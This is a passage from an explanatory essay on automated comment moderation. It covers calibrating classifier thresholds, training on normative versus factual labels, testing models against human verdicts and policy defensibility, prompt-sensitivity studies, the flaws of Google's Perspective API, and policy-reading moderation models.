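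The forum can find the new threshold by collecting verdicts on a few hundred comments with a range of scores. It groups comments with similar scores, calculates the share of violations in each group, and finds the score at which that share passes 50%. This is a form of calibration, which means checking whether a score of, say, 0.8 corresponds to an 80% rate of violations, and correcting it if not. Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025) prove in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* that moving the threshold this way gives the same decisions as correcting every score, provided that the true rate never falls as the score rises. They also prove that no other method that uses only the score can do better.

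Skipping this step can lead to wrong decisions even when the forum has applied the error-cost formula correctly. *Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (2026) gives a medical screening example in which missing a disease is twice as bad as a false alarm, so the best threshold is 1/3. One group of patients has a 40% risk and should be flagged. But an overconfident model, which pushes its estimates too close to 0 or 1, gives them a score of 0.229, so the system classifies them all as healthy.

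### When no threshold works

Suppose two comments both have a factual score of 60%. One insults another reader with an obscene word, and 55% of people applying the guidelines would call it a violation. The other quotes the same insult to object to it, and only 20% would call it a violation. The forum wants to remove the first and keep the second.

If the threshold is 0.6 or lower, the system removes both comments, and if it is higher, the system keeps both. Either way, it makes one mistake. Calibration doesn't help, because it gives both comments the same corrected score of 37.5%, the average of 55% and 20%. Perez-Lebel and colleagues call this variation among items with the same score "grouping loss". It does the most damage when the average is close to the threshold, because the items' true probabilities are then most likely to fall on different sides of it.

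A rule's purpose is an obvious cause of such pairs, because there is less reason to enforce a ban on insults against somebody who is objecting to one. But differences in the cost of errors can also produce them. Suppose that six of ten labellers are 90% sure that one comment breaks the rules and 60% of another group of ten are 60% sure about a second comment, while the remaining four in each group are only 30% sure. If labellers answer yes whenever they are more than 50% sure, both comments get 60% yes answers. If they must be at least 75% sure, the first comment still gets 60% but the second gets none. Yes-or-no answers don't record this difference in certainty. A higher threshold may therefore not fully correct the model, even if factual and normative labellers differ only in how sure they need to be. Asking factual labellers how confident they are might help, but nobody appears to have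 tested this.

It is unclear how many such pairs a real forum would have. Balagopalan and colleagues compared the two labels item by item and found many normative labels outside the range the factual ones would suggest. For meals, pets and comments, they were usually lower. A uniform shift would also put many items outside that range, and with only 20 labellers per item, some scatter is inevitable. The results do show that the average shift was much larger for meals and pets than for clothing and comments, so a developer can't work out a correction for one rule and apply it to another.

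A forum can look for the problem by comparing verdicts on different kinds of comment with similar scores, such as direct and quoted insults. If quoted insults are consistently judged violations less often, the forum can calibrate scores for the two kinds separately. In the example, the corrected scores would be 55% and 20%, so a threshold of 50% would separate them. Perez-Lebel and colleagues propose an automated version, which groups items using the model's internal representation of them and corrects each group's scores separately.

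They tested it along with eight other methods on six existing language models and 14 collections of hate speech labels. Simple calibration took little computing time, and more elaborate calibration methods did no better. Retraining a model's last layer on the new labels helped more, as did training a second model on the first one's output, although one version of this took about ten million times as much computing time as simple calibration. Correcting groups separately took less computing time than either but helped less. The study did not compare factual labels with normative ones, so it shows only that better thresholds often leave room for improvement when a forum moves a model to a new set of labels.

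### Choices in training

Suppose that the forum decides to collect verdicts, along with the reasons for them. One way to use both is to have a single model predict the verdict and the three features at once. Balagopalan and colleagues did this in 2023. For each answer, the training procedure calculated a penalty that grows as the model's score moves away from the label, and then minimized

total penalty = ¼ × (verdict + feature 1 + feature 2 + feature 3)

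Because the four answers have equal weight, the three about features make up three quarters of the total. A forum that cares mostly about verdicts could give the verdict more weight. Nothing forces the answers to agree, so the model can, for example, predict a violation but none of the features that would justify one. The main comparison trained models this way on both kinds of label, so it shows that normative labels work better within this design, but not whether predicting the features improves the verdicts.

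Alternatively, the model can first predict whether a comment contains each feature (negative remarks, a threat or obscene language), and a separate step can calculate the verdict from those predictions alone. A moderator can then see which prediction caused a removal and correct it. But the developer has to decide how to combine uncertain predictions. If all three features score 0.4, a system that first turns each score into a yes or no at 0.5 will find no violation. A system that treats the features as independent will calculate the chance of at least one as 1 − 0.6³ = 0.78 and remove the comment.

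A feature-first model also discards everything that isn't on its list. It can't distinguish an insult from a quoted insult unless the developer adds a feature for quotation or trains the "obscene language" feature on the reasons people gave for their verdicts. The 2023 experiment did not test this design. Its fact-trained models could use anything in the photo or comment, and they learned to predict violations that the researchers had already derived from each labeller's answers. It is still unknown how a feature-first model would compare if trained on either kind of label.

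Another choice is whether to train on each person's label or on an average. Balagopalan and colleagues used individual labels, partly to have more training data. This probably mattered less than it seems. If 14 of 20 people find a violation and the model's score is *s*, the average penalty under the method they used is

−[0.7 × log(s) + 0.3 × log(1 − s)]

which is lowest when s = 0.7. A single averaged label of 0.7 gives exactly the same formula. Twenty labels per comment make the target more precise, but they don't show the model any new comments.

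Majority labels hide how close each vote was, so a model trained on them learns to be equally confident about close cases and clear ones. Individual labels are worth keeping if some comments have more labellers than others, or if the model will predict how particular people would judge.

The cheapest option may be fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of new examples. A model trained on factual labels has already learned to recognize threats and obscene words. The forum could then use verdicts on a few hundred comments to teach it which threats and obscene words people would remove. At about five cents per judgment, 20 verdicts on each of 500 comments would cost $500.

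Balagopalan and colleagues suggest this only as a "potential remedy". The hate speech results make it plausible, since retraining just the last layer usually beat calibration. The 2023 results also suggest that a small number of verdicts can be valuable. Normative labels for between 70 and 700 items, depending on the code, gave about the same accuracy as factual labels for all 1,400 or so. Nobody seems to have measured whether a model fine-tuned on 500 verdicts does better than one trained on those 500 verdicts from the start. The forum could easily try both. It could also use a language model that reads the guidelines directly, with or without extra training in reading policies.

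### Setting the final threshold

Once the forum has a model trained on verdicts, it has to choose a threshold for that model too. A threshold of 0.5 roughly follows the majority. If the forum thinks a wrongful removal is three times as bad as a missed violation, the error-cost formula seems to imply a threshold of 0.75.

But the labellers may already have allowed for the harm of a wrongful removal. If each of them said yes only when she was at least 75% sure, a threshold of 0.75 would count that harm twice. The system would then remove a comment only if three quarters of people were each at least 75% sure that it broke the rules. The forum might want to be that cautious, but it should decide so deliberately. It can reduce the confusion by telling labellers whether to give the answer they think is most likely or to say no when in doubt.

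The harm done by a mistake can also differ between comments. Elkan gives the example of a bank deciding whether to refuse a credit card payment. Refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 by annoying the customer, and refusing a fraudulent one gains it $20 by preventing further fraud. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, while approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. On those figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment if the chance of fraud is above about 15%, and a $1,000 payment if it is above about 4%, which means refusing many large payments that are probably legitimate.

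A forum could likewise set a threshold for each of its rules. If leaving up a real threat is four times as bad as removing a harmless comment, the threshold for threats should be 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2. For obscene language, where a wrongful removal may be the worse mistake, the threshold could be 0.75. This requires a model that estimates the probability of a violation separately for each rule, and labels that record which rule people thought a comment broke.

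Developers sometimes adjust the training data instead to reflect how bad each kind of error is. To make a model behave at a threshold of 0.5 as it otherwise would at 0.75, they can include three times as many comments that break no rule, or give each of those comments three times the weight. Elkan advises against this for the methods he studied, and recommends training on the unaltered data and setting the threshold afterwards. The forum can then change how it weighs the errors without retraining the model.

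## Testing whether the model judges as it should

After training a model and setting a threshold, a forum still doesn't know how often the system reaches the verdict people would reach under the guidelines. The simplest way to find out, as Balagopalan and colleagues advise, is to test it on verdicts from the place where it will be used. The forum sets aside some of its comments, doesn't use them to train the model or choose the threshold, and asks people to judge them under the current guidelines.

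Suppose a model trained on factual labels removes 200 of 1,000 such comments. The table compares these removals with two sets of labels.

| | Against factual labels | Against verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Violations in the test set | 200 | 110 |
| Violations removed | 180 | 100 |
| False positives | 20 | 100 |
| False negatives | 20 | 10 |
| Accuracy | 96% | 89% |
| F1 | 90% | 65% |

Accuracy, the share of all comments that the system classifies correctly, falls only from 96% to 89%, although half of the removals are now mistakes. A system that removed nothing would also score 89%, because 890 of the comments broke no rule. F1 is more revealing here. It combines precision, the share of removals that were right, with recall, the share of violations that the system removed:

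F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision against the verdicts is 50% and recall is 91%, so F1 is 65%. But F1 doesn't show which kind of error is more common, so the forum should report false positives and false negatives separately.

Test comments should resemble the ones the system will judge. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.5 had an F1 of 0.92 on posts that the social network Bluesky had already flagged, but 0.60 on random posts. However, random samples contain few violations. Only about 27 of the 1,000 random posts broke Bluesky's rules, so any estimate of recall depends on those 27. A forum can add comments that readers reported, as long as it gives them less weight when it calculates the overall results.

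The forum also needs separate results for contentious comments and for different groups, both of commenters and of the people they write about. Small groups need extra test comments. If the system wrongly removes 5 of 50 acceptable comments by members of one group, its long-run error rate for that group could plausibly be from 3% to 22%.

Finally, the verdicts go out of date when the guidelines change. *Case as Judge* (2026) describes a moderation test of 50,000 posts in which a policy change alters the correct answer for 10,000.

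### Agreement with people or with the rules?

Testing a model against people's verdicts counts every disagreement as a mistake. In *Escaping the Agreement Trap*, O'Herlihy and Català (2026), two researchers at Reddit, object that written rules often permit more than one decision. They propose asking whether a decision is defensible, meaning that someone could derive it from the rules. In April 2026 they reported applying this test to more than 193,000 decisions that a model had made about Reddit content. None of these decisions took effect.

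A second language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, audits each decision. It receives the content, Reddit's sitewide rules, the community's own rules, past cases and the proposed decision. It then fills in a form in a fixed order:

1. how the decision might follow from the rules
2. which rule supports it
3. how much weight past cases carry
4. whether the rules would also support the opposite decision
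5. how defensible the decision is, from level 1 to level 3.

A decision is at level 1 if an explicit rule clearly authorizes it, and at level 2 if the rules are ambiguous but could reasonably support it. It is at level 3, or indefensible, if no rule authorizes it or the reasoning relies on ideas that aren't in the rules. Two figures summarize the audits:

defensibility index = decisions at level 1 or 2 / all decisions

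ambiguity index = decisions whose opposite the rules would also support / all decisions

In a random sample of 26,902 decisions from 398 communities, the model's F1 against human labels was 45.7%, but its defensibility index was 92.3%. Of its false negatives against those labels, 79.8% were defensible. The ambiguity index was 18.3%.

The gap of 46.6 points exaggerates the difference between the two standards. F1 ignores content that both the model and the humans left up, while the defensibility index includes it, and leaving up a harmless post is easy to defend. O'Herlihy and Català's other main sample, which has extra contested cases, allows a fairer comparison. There, F1 was 54.3% and the defensibility index was 87.3%, a gap of 33 points. But the model disagreed with the human labels on 6,760 of 19,899 decisions, so it agreed on 66% of them, which is only 21 points below the defensibility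 index. The paper's figures imply roughly this breakdown:

| | Defensible | Indefensible |
|---|---|---|
| Model agreed with the human label | 60% | 6% |
| Model disagreed with the human label | 27% | 7% |

A test of agreement counts the bottom row as errors, and a test of defensibility counts the right-hand column. The two tests give the same result for about two thirds of the sample.

O'Herlihy and Català propose using the indices to decide where a model may act alone. Their gate admits communities with at least 25 audited decisions, a defensibility index of at least 90% and an ambiguity index of at most 15%, and sends everything else to human reviewers. It would automate 78.6% of decisions and reduce the share of indefensible decisions among those automated from 5.66% to 2.72%. They call this a 64.9% reduction, but the two figures give 52%. Reddit had not put the gate into use when they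 wrote. One weakness is the small minimum sample, since a community where 85% of decisions are really defensible has about a one in four chance of reaching 90% in a sample of 25.

### The case for each standard

Users can consult only the written rules. Someone who follows them has a fair complaint if her post is removed for a reason that isn't in them. A test of agreement with moderators also rewards a model for copying their prejudices.

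Moderators don't offer a single standard to copy, either. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) found that about one in seven moderation cases in 24 Reddit communities was disputed, often because a human had overruled a bot. The study treated the last decision as correct, so the "right answer" could depend on who reviewed the case last. When two members of Majumdar's team judged which of two models had made the better decision about a Bluesky post, their agreement was only 0.27 on the kappa scale, where 1 is perfect.

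Testing against the rules can also show that the rules need revising. O'Herlihy and Català had the auditor assess 37,286 decisions from the community r/AskReddit under three versions of its rules. More detailed rules reduced ambiguity that retraining the model would not have removed. The ambiguity index fell from 18.2% when the auditor saw only the rules' headings to 8.8% with short descriptions and 7.4% with the full text. The defensibility index changed little, from 97.4% to 98.1%.

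The best argument for using people's verdicts as the standard, as Balagopalan and colleagues did, is that institutions write rules for people to apply with judgment. Reddit's approach gives this some support, since O'Herlihy and Català explain that it deliberately keeps its rules broad so that moderators can handle situations nobody foresaw. A moderator who removes something the wording doesn't quite cover may therefore be applying the rules as Reddit intended.

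A defensibility test would also miss much of the problem that the 2023 experiment found. Suppose a model bars every school meal that contains a noticeable amount of fried food. It can cite the rule against "a significant amount" each time, and an auditor could reasonably put each decision at level 2. If most people would have allowed half of those meals, the model would be consistently harsher than people but could still have a defensibility index close to 100%.

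Unwritten norms can make people's judgments more lenient or more strict. The labellers in 2023 gave meals and dogs the benefit of the doubt, while people on Reddit often removed things that the model could defensibly have left up. Testing a model against human verdicts would push it to copy both habits.

The forum can use both standards. It should not let a system make decisions that no rule supports, even if moderators would have agreed. Where the rules allow either decision, people's verdicts are the better guide. If moderators regularly enforce an unwritten norm, the forum should either add it to the guidelines or tell them to stop.

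### One language model grading another

The obvious objection to the Reddit study is that the defensibility index may only measure how one language model rates another's work. O'Herlihy and Català reply that their auditor has a narrower task than most model judges, since it checks whether a decision follows from a given text. But deciding whether a comment counts as "harassment" is usually the hard part of applying the text, and two models may make the same mistake there.

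Their best evidence is a survey in which 121 people rated 30 cases. The ratings correlated with the auditor's levels at 0.66. The r/AskReddit experiment helps too, because an auditor that ignored the rules would not have found less ambiguity as they became more detailed. The researchers also deliberately reversed 123 decisions, and their checks caught 115. Another argument seems backwards. They write that the defensibility index would be low if the auditor simply preferred the model's decisions, but such a bias would produce a high index, which is what they found.

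The auditor can also be inconsistent. In a test of 100 decisions, half of them chosen because their earlier audits had varied, it assessed each decision 1,000 times. It classified 44 of the decisions as indefensible in 10% to 90% of runs. In one calibration test, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite both made the decisions and audited them.

Adding more auditors helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven model families how pairs of sentences were logically related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If *k* judges make errors with an average correlation of *φ*, they are worth about as much as this number of independent judges:

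k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

For the nine models, *φ* was 0.391 on the main dataset, which gives 2.18. On 51 of 1,000 items, all nine were wrong. Judging moderation decisions is a different task, but other research also finds that model judges share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that model judges overrate weaker models, especially those from the same provider, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have made the same mistake. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds shared errors even between two different kinds of judge.

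A forum that uses a model as an auditor should therefore ask people to repeat a random sample of the audits without seeing the model's answers. The sample should include decisions that the auditor approved, since these will include the errors it shares with the model it audits.

### Changing details that should not matter

A model can score well on a fixed set of comments even if its verdicts depend on irrelevant wording. To test for this, the forum can change one detail of a comment at a time and see whether the verdict changes. It first needs to measure how often the model gives different verdicts on the same unchanged comment.

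van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, did this with 2,939 posts from a Reddit community where people describe a personal conflict and ask who was at fault. Some of their edits were trivial, such as changing the weather. Others retold the story from a different point of view. They also tried asking the models to explain themselves before giving a verdict instead of afterwards, using 100 unedited posts.

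| Model | Verdicts differed across three identical runs | Changed after a trivial edit | Changed with point of view | Changed when the explanation came first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 21% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 13% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 30% |

On average, trivial edits changed 7.5% of verdicts, about as many as the models' own inconsistency would produce, though they changed GPT-4.1's verdicts at nearly twice its own rate of inconsistency. Retelling the stories from a different point of view changed 24.3%. The narrator's viewpoint may not be the only cause, because the retold stories also dropped the community's slang, which may have signalled whose standards to apply.

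Moving the same instructions from the user's message to the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, changed 22.5% of verdicts. Four models designed to reason at length, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, still changed 19.4% of their verdicts when the researchers varied the format. A forum should therefore test the exact prompt it plans to use and retest whenever it edits that prompt.

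A model's judgments can even depend on which letter labels each answer. In a moderation task, *Safety-Flag* (2026) swapped the letters assigned to "flag" and "do not flag". On one benchmark, the swap cut Gemma-2-9B's false-alarm rate from 26% to 4% but raised its rate of missed violations from 6% to 46%. A developer would raise the threshold for flagging after testing only the original lettering, but lower it after testing only the swapped lettering.

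In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) added short, unrelated stories, such as one about a foul smell, to moral questions. With an unpleasant story in its instructions, the small model Gemma-3-4B became 48 percentage points more likely to call everyday behaviour wrong. The effects on GPT-4.1 were consistently smaller. Telling models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help, and it made two of the small models more sensitive to the stories.

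Their study also shows why a stress test needs a neutral comparison. On another set of questions, each with one clearly right option, models were up to 30 points less likely to choose that option with an unpleasant story than with no story. The drop was at most 9 points when compared with a neutral story, which suggests that much of the effect came from adding any story at all.

Words such as "must" and "should" need a separate test, because they can lead a model to see an obligation where there is none. Park, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Deontological Keyword Bias*, added such words to everyday sentences that expressed no real obligation. GPT-4o classified 2% of the original sentences as expressing an obligation, and 98% of the altered ones. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share rose from 0% to 54%. The words also affected people, but less strongly. On a scale from 0 to 5, people's average rating of how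 clearly the sentences expressed an obligation rose from 1.90 to 3.33, while GPT-4o's rose from 0.10 to 4.90.

The main prompt asked whether a sentence was "deontic", a technical word that arguably fits any sentence containing "must". But the effect persisted when the researchers asked directly about obligation. Showing the models worked examples with reasons reduced the effect. A forum could check whether its system treats "You should read the article first" as more hostile than "Reading the article first would help".

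Most of the models in these tests are from 2024 and 2025. Newer ones may be steadier, but a forum can't assume so without running similar tests.

### Changing context that should matter

A model that always gave the same verdict would pass every test in which the verdict should stay the same. So the forum also needs test pairs in which people judge the two comments differently, such as a direct insult and a quoted one.

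In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) tested 22 models on dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule, such as killing a gang leader to save hostages. They changed the context by spelling out the benefits of breaking the rule, describing the victims' suffering vividly, or making the victims members of the decision-maker's family. Most of these changes made models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule.

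People's judgments shifted too. In a survey of 132 people covering 20 dilemmas, family ties had the largest effect (12.2 points), followed by vivid suffering (10.5) and explicit benefits (8.3), whereas most models responded most strongly to the benefits. A model's agreement with people on the original dilemmas also poorly predicted how closely its shifts would match theirs. OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B agreed with people on only 35% of the original dilemmas, but its shifts after vivid descriptions had a correlation of 0.61 with theirs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed on 50%, with a correlation of 0.20. With so few dilemmas, these correlations are imprecise.

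Deciding which changes should matter is itself a normative judgment. Shaw and colleagues treated emotional stories as irrelevant because they had nothing to do with the question, while Sauter and Schirmer treated the victims' distress as relevant. A forum shouldn't leave this choice to whoever writes the test. It can ask people to judge both versions of each comment, then compare the shift in their verdicts with the shift in the model's scores. If people would remove the direct insult much more often than the quoted one, scores of 0.60 and 0.58 show that the model barely distinguishes between them.

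### Testing the reasons

A model can correctly flag a comment for removal, but for a reason that the forum would not want to give the commenter. Majumdar and colleagues describe a crude Bluesky post about Christ that two models both flagged. Gemma 4 classified it as intolerance because it targeted Christians, and Qwen 3.5 classified it as rude because of its language. A test that only checked whether each model flagged the post would score them the same, but the writer would need a different argument to appeal each decision.

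The forum can compare the rule the model cites with the reasons people gave for their verdicts. It can also look for rules the model never cites. On posts that Bluesky had already flagged, Gemma 4 never cited about half of the policy's 177 rules. Perhaps none of the posts broke those rules, or perhaps the model overlooked them.

A plausible explanation may still have little to do with how the model reached its verdict. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) discusses this as the "facsimile problem", in which a model imitates the form of moral reasoning without stable commitments behind it. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) found that some of the 13 models it studied gave justifications that did not match the actions they chose. One way to check an explanation is to delete the feature it cites and run the model again. If the model's stated reason for removing a comment was a threat,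 but it still removes the comment without the threat, that reason probably did not decide the verdict.

Grading the quality of reasons is harder than checking a citation. For each moral dilemma in MoReBench, philosophers listed criteria that a good analysis should meet. On 100 of the dilemmas, analyses by Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 68% and 72%. Zhu and Lazar argue in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) that the test underrates the models. When they asked the same models to write such lists, the lists covered 84 to 89% of the philosophers' criteria. They also found that 44% of the philosophers' criteria broke the benchmark's requirement to be general, and that rewriting those criteria raised the models' scores by 18.4 points on average.

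The results leave some doubt about what the lists measure. Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, covered 81% of the philosophers' points in its lists but scored only 54% on its analyses. Naming the relevant considerations may be fairly easy, or the grading model may have graded the lists too leniently. Either way, a model that can list considerations may still weigh them badly in a particular case.

In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) grade a model's weighing of the relevant features separately from its ability to identify them, explain why they matter and reach a coherent judgment. They also test whether the model notices that it lacks information. A forum could test this with replies that would be friendly teasing in one conversation and abuse in another, showing the model each reply without the rest of the conversation. The right response is to ask for the missing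 messages or pass the case to a moderator, so the test must allow answers other than "remove" or "keep".

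## Content moderation

For years, websites that used software to judge comments usually scored them for a feature such as toxicity and acted on those above a threshold. Newer systems take the site's own policy as input and judge whether a comment breaks it. Their output is at least an attempt to answer the normative question the site faces, whereas a toxicity score answers a factual one.

### What Perspective's score measured

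The most widely used scoring service has been Perspective, from Google's Jigsaw unit. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, and the New York Times, Vox Media and the commenting company OpenWeb built it into their comment systems, according to *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026).

Jigsaw's published definition requires a toxic comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, but Hartmann and colleagues point out that the labelling instructions required only one of the two. The parking comment is arguably rude but unlikely to drive anyone away, so a labeller following the instructions could have marked it as toxic even though it isn't toxic by the published definition.

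The prediction about people leaving is also doubtful. In one experiment, removing toxic posts from people's social media feeds led them to spend less time there. Toxic conversations on Twitter also tended to draw more replies than others. The same comment can repel one reader and attract another, so labellers can't tell from the text alone what effect it will have.

The score is also easy to misread. Jigsaw adjusted it to a collection in which half of the comments were toxic, and few forums are like that. Suppose that a score of 0.8 really does mean an 80% chance of toxicity in the half-toxic collection. Toxic comments there get that score four times as often as other comments do. On a forum where only 5% of comments are toxic, there are 19 other comments for each toxic one, so the chance that a comment scored at 0.8 is toxic is

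4 / (4 + 19) = 17%

The score would have to reach 0.95 for the chance to be 50%. This is the favourable case, because Hartmann and colleagues argue that the scores don't reliably match any real quantity, including the share of labellers who would agree.

Perspective scores each comment without the conversation around it. It tends to overrate the toxicity of African-American English, reclaimed slurs and replies that argue against hate speech, and in Jigsaw's early tests it rated "I am a gay man" as toxic. One abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97. Outsiders can measure these errors but can't trace their cause, because Jigsaw published little about who labelled the comments.

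### How sites acted on the score

A site doesn't have to remove a comment that gets a high score. *Hybrid Moderation in Practice* (Barnoy, 2026) describes OpenWeb's system, which combines Perspective with other signals. The system mainly determines whether a comment is published and then sent to a moderator to check, or held until a moderator approves it.

Holding a harmless comment for an hour does less damage than deleting it, so the threshold for holding can be lower. If leaving a violation up until the moderator arrives is twice as bad as delaying a harmless comment, the error-cost formula gives a threshold of 1 / (1 + 2), or about 0.33. But the formula needs a probability, and a Perspective score of 0.33 doesn't correspond to a 33% probability on a typical forum, so the site would first have to calibrate the score on its own comments.

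### Research that relied on Perspective

Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Eighteen were critiques. Of the rest, 83 mostly compared Perspective with other detectors, 50 used it to measure online discussion, 29 used it to filter language models' training text, and 61 used it to grade language models' output.

Many of these researchers turned the score into a yes or no at a threshold such as 0.7, often without reporting the threshold. Some also used the score to measure something else. When other researchers compared the scores with human judgments of political incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress, no threshold gave an F1 above 0.33.

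Jigsaw also retrained the model without announcing every update. When researchers rescored a collection of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way. The number classed as toxic fell by 49%.

The most worrying use of Perspective was circular. Some developers removed text that it flagged from their training data, and researchers then used it to evaluate the resulting models. If Perspective misclassified a dialect as abuse, developers would remove text in that dialect, and the model would score well for not writing in it.

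Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that Perspective's faults are well known partly because Jigsaw published more than its competitors. Perspective also detected hate speech better than academic models in realistic tests, though still poorly. They therefore make a stronger case against relying on one company's score than against Perspective itself.

Jigsaw's Perspective API will close on December 31, 2026, and *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* offers no direct migration support. Switching to another classifier may not change much, because Detoxify, the most popular open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's data, and OpenAI's moderation service has thirteen fixed categories that a forum can't redefine.

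### People who see incivility and would still keep the comment

Barnoy's study compares decisions about the same comments by users, an automated system and professional moderators. OpenWeb showed 863 registered users ten real comments from AOL's comment sections, two from each of five categories. For each one it asked, "What do you think we should do with the comment?" Users chose to leave or remove it, then gave a reason. Barnoy compared their 8,588 decisions with what the system and a paid moderator had done with each comment.

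| Comment | Users who would keep it | Automated system | Moderator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doxxing (exposing private details), first | 91% | Published | Published |
| Personal attack, first | 83% | Published | Published |
| Violence, first | 82% | Published | Published |
| Doxxing, second | 78% | Published | Blocked |
| Sexually explicit, first | 67% | Published | Blocked |
| Hate speech, first | 58% | Published | Blocked |
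| Personal attack, second | 56% | Held | Blocked |
| Violence, second | 51% | Held | Blocked |
| Hate speech, second | 50% | Held | Published |
| Sexually explicit, second | 45% | Published | Published |

Users chose to keep a comment in 66% of their decisions. Of the ten comments, the moderators published five and the system published seven. A majority vote among users would have kept nine.

In 38.2% of the decisions to keep a comment, users said it was not toxic. In another 34.8%, they agreed that it was uncivil but said this was not enough to justify removal. This second group treated whether a comment was uncivil and whether to remove it as separate questions.

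A short calculation shows what this could do to a training set. The 34.8% comes to about 1,976 decisions. Adding the 2,910 decisions to remove gives 4,886, or 57% of the total, in which the user apparently saw something wrong with the comment. Only 34% of decisions were to remove it. A forum that asked these users whether comments were uncivil, and treated each yes as a vote for removal, could count 23 percentage points too many. (The 57% is slightly too high as a measure of incivility, because some people wanted comments removed for being untrue or misleading.)

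Unlike in the 2023 experiment, the same person gave both answers, so the gap can't come from differences between groups. But users picked most reasons from a list after making their decisions, and "toxic but not enough" may have been a convenient choice for those who had kept a comment. They also never saw the site's rules, so their answers are normative labels but not verdicts under a policy.

That makes the difference between users and moderators hard to interpret. Moderators had to apply a policy and answer to an employer. They may also have seen the conversation, whereas users saw only the text of each comment. Barnoy declines to treat either group as the correct standard.

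Ten comments are also far too few to show how any of the three would judge comments in general. The moderators' 50% is five decisions out of ten, so one different decision would have made it 40% or 60%. Users' percentages for the two comments about violence differed by 32 points, more than the difference between the most and least tolerated categories. More users would make the percentages for these ten comments more precise, but wouldn't show what people think of other comments.

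Barnoy reports that users agreed with the automated system in 65% of decisions and with the moderators in 54%. A system that published everything would have agreed with users in 66%, so the result mostly reflects that users and the system both let most of these comments through. The study also left out comments that the system had filtered before any moderator saw them, which might have shown more disagreement.

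These problems affect the finding about reasons less, because it requires only that some comments exist that people dislike but would keep. How common such comments are on a real forum is unknown.

### Putting the policy in the prompt

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that a conventional classifier has no access to the policy behind its labels, so developers have to retrain it when the policy changes.

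A policy-reading model receives the policy and the comment together, in a format that varies by model. *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark for such models, reproduces the formats of two. gpt-oss-safeguard gets the policy in the message reserved for the developer's instructions and the conversation in the user's message. DynaGuard-8B gets a numbered list of rules followed by a transcript. It returns a pass or a fail and, if the developer wants, a few sentences of reasoning about each rule.

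For the imaginary forum, the prompt would contain the three guidelines and the parking comment. If the moderators decided that "damn" was acceptable, they could add a sentence to the guidelines and get new verdicts the same day. Hartmann and colleagues warn that this lets whoever writes the prompt define abuse, and that developers rarely track prompt versions carefully.

Most general-purpose language models can attempt this task, but some developers train models specifically for it. OpenAI first built an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, by giving a model policies and content to label and rewarding it for reaching the same verdicts as human experts. In October 2025 the company released gpt-oss-safeguard, a public version of the approach, in two sizes.

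In one test, OpenAI gave each model several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if every verdict was right. gpt-oss-safeguard-120b scored 46.3%, compared with 43.2% for the much larger GPT-5 Thinking and 52.2% for Safety Reasoner, according to OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025). These scores are lower than the models' accuracy on individual policies. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, but if there were five and errors were independent, a model that was right 86% of the time on each would get all five right only 47% of the time.

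The same report says a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still beat gpt-oss-safeguard, so collecting verdicts remains worthwhile for difficult rules. It also says the model's written reasoning can include things that aren't in the policy, so a forum should check that reasoning before giving it to users as the official explanation.

Reading a policy for every comment is also slow and expensive. In some product launches, OpenAI used as much as 16% of its total computing power for safety reasoning. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to flag relevant content, which Safety Reasoner then evaluates. The classifiers need a low threshold for flagging content, because anything they miss never reaches the larger model.

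### Training a model on contradictory policies

A model can seem to follow a policy while relying on a general idea of what is offensive, because the two give the same answer under most policies. To separate them, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, trained a small language model on the same content under policies that classified it differently.

They built the training data as follows:

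1. They wrote a policy for one subject, such as hate speech, with a definition, a list of what breaks it, a list of exceptions and some borderline examples.
2. They had Claude 3 Opus rewrite the policy in different words with the same meaning, and lightly corrected the result.
3. SafetyKit, a moderation tool powered by GPT-4, labelled a collection of content under each wording.
4. They set aside everything that received the same label twice. For the rest, they chose the label that better fitted the original policy.
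5. They revised the policy to remove the ambiguities this exposed, and repeated the process until the labels from the two wordings matched with an F1 above 0.9.
6. They wrote four more versions of the policy, from very permissive to very strict, and put each through the same process. For some subjects they also made small changes, such as removing one group from a list of protected groups.
7. They combined all the data into sets of three (a policy, a piece of content and the correct label) and trained Google's Gemma 2 9B to return a 1 or a 0.

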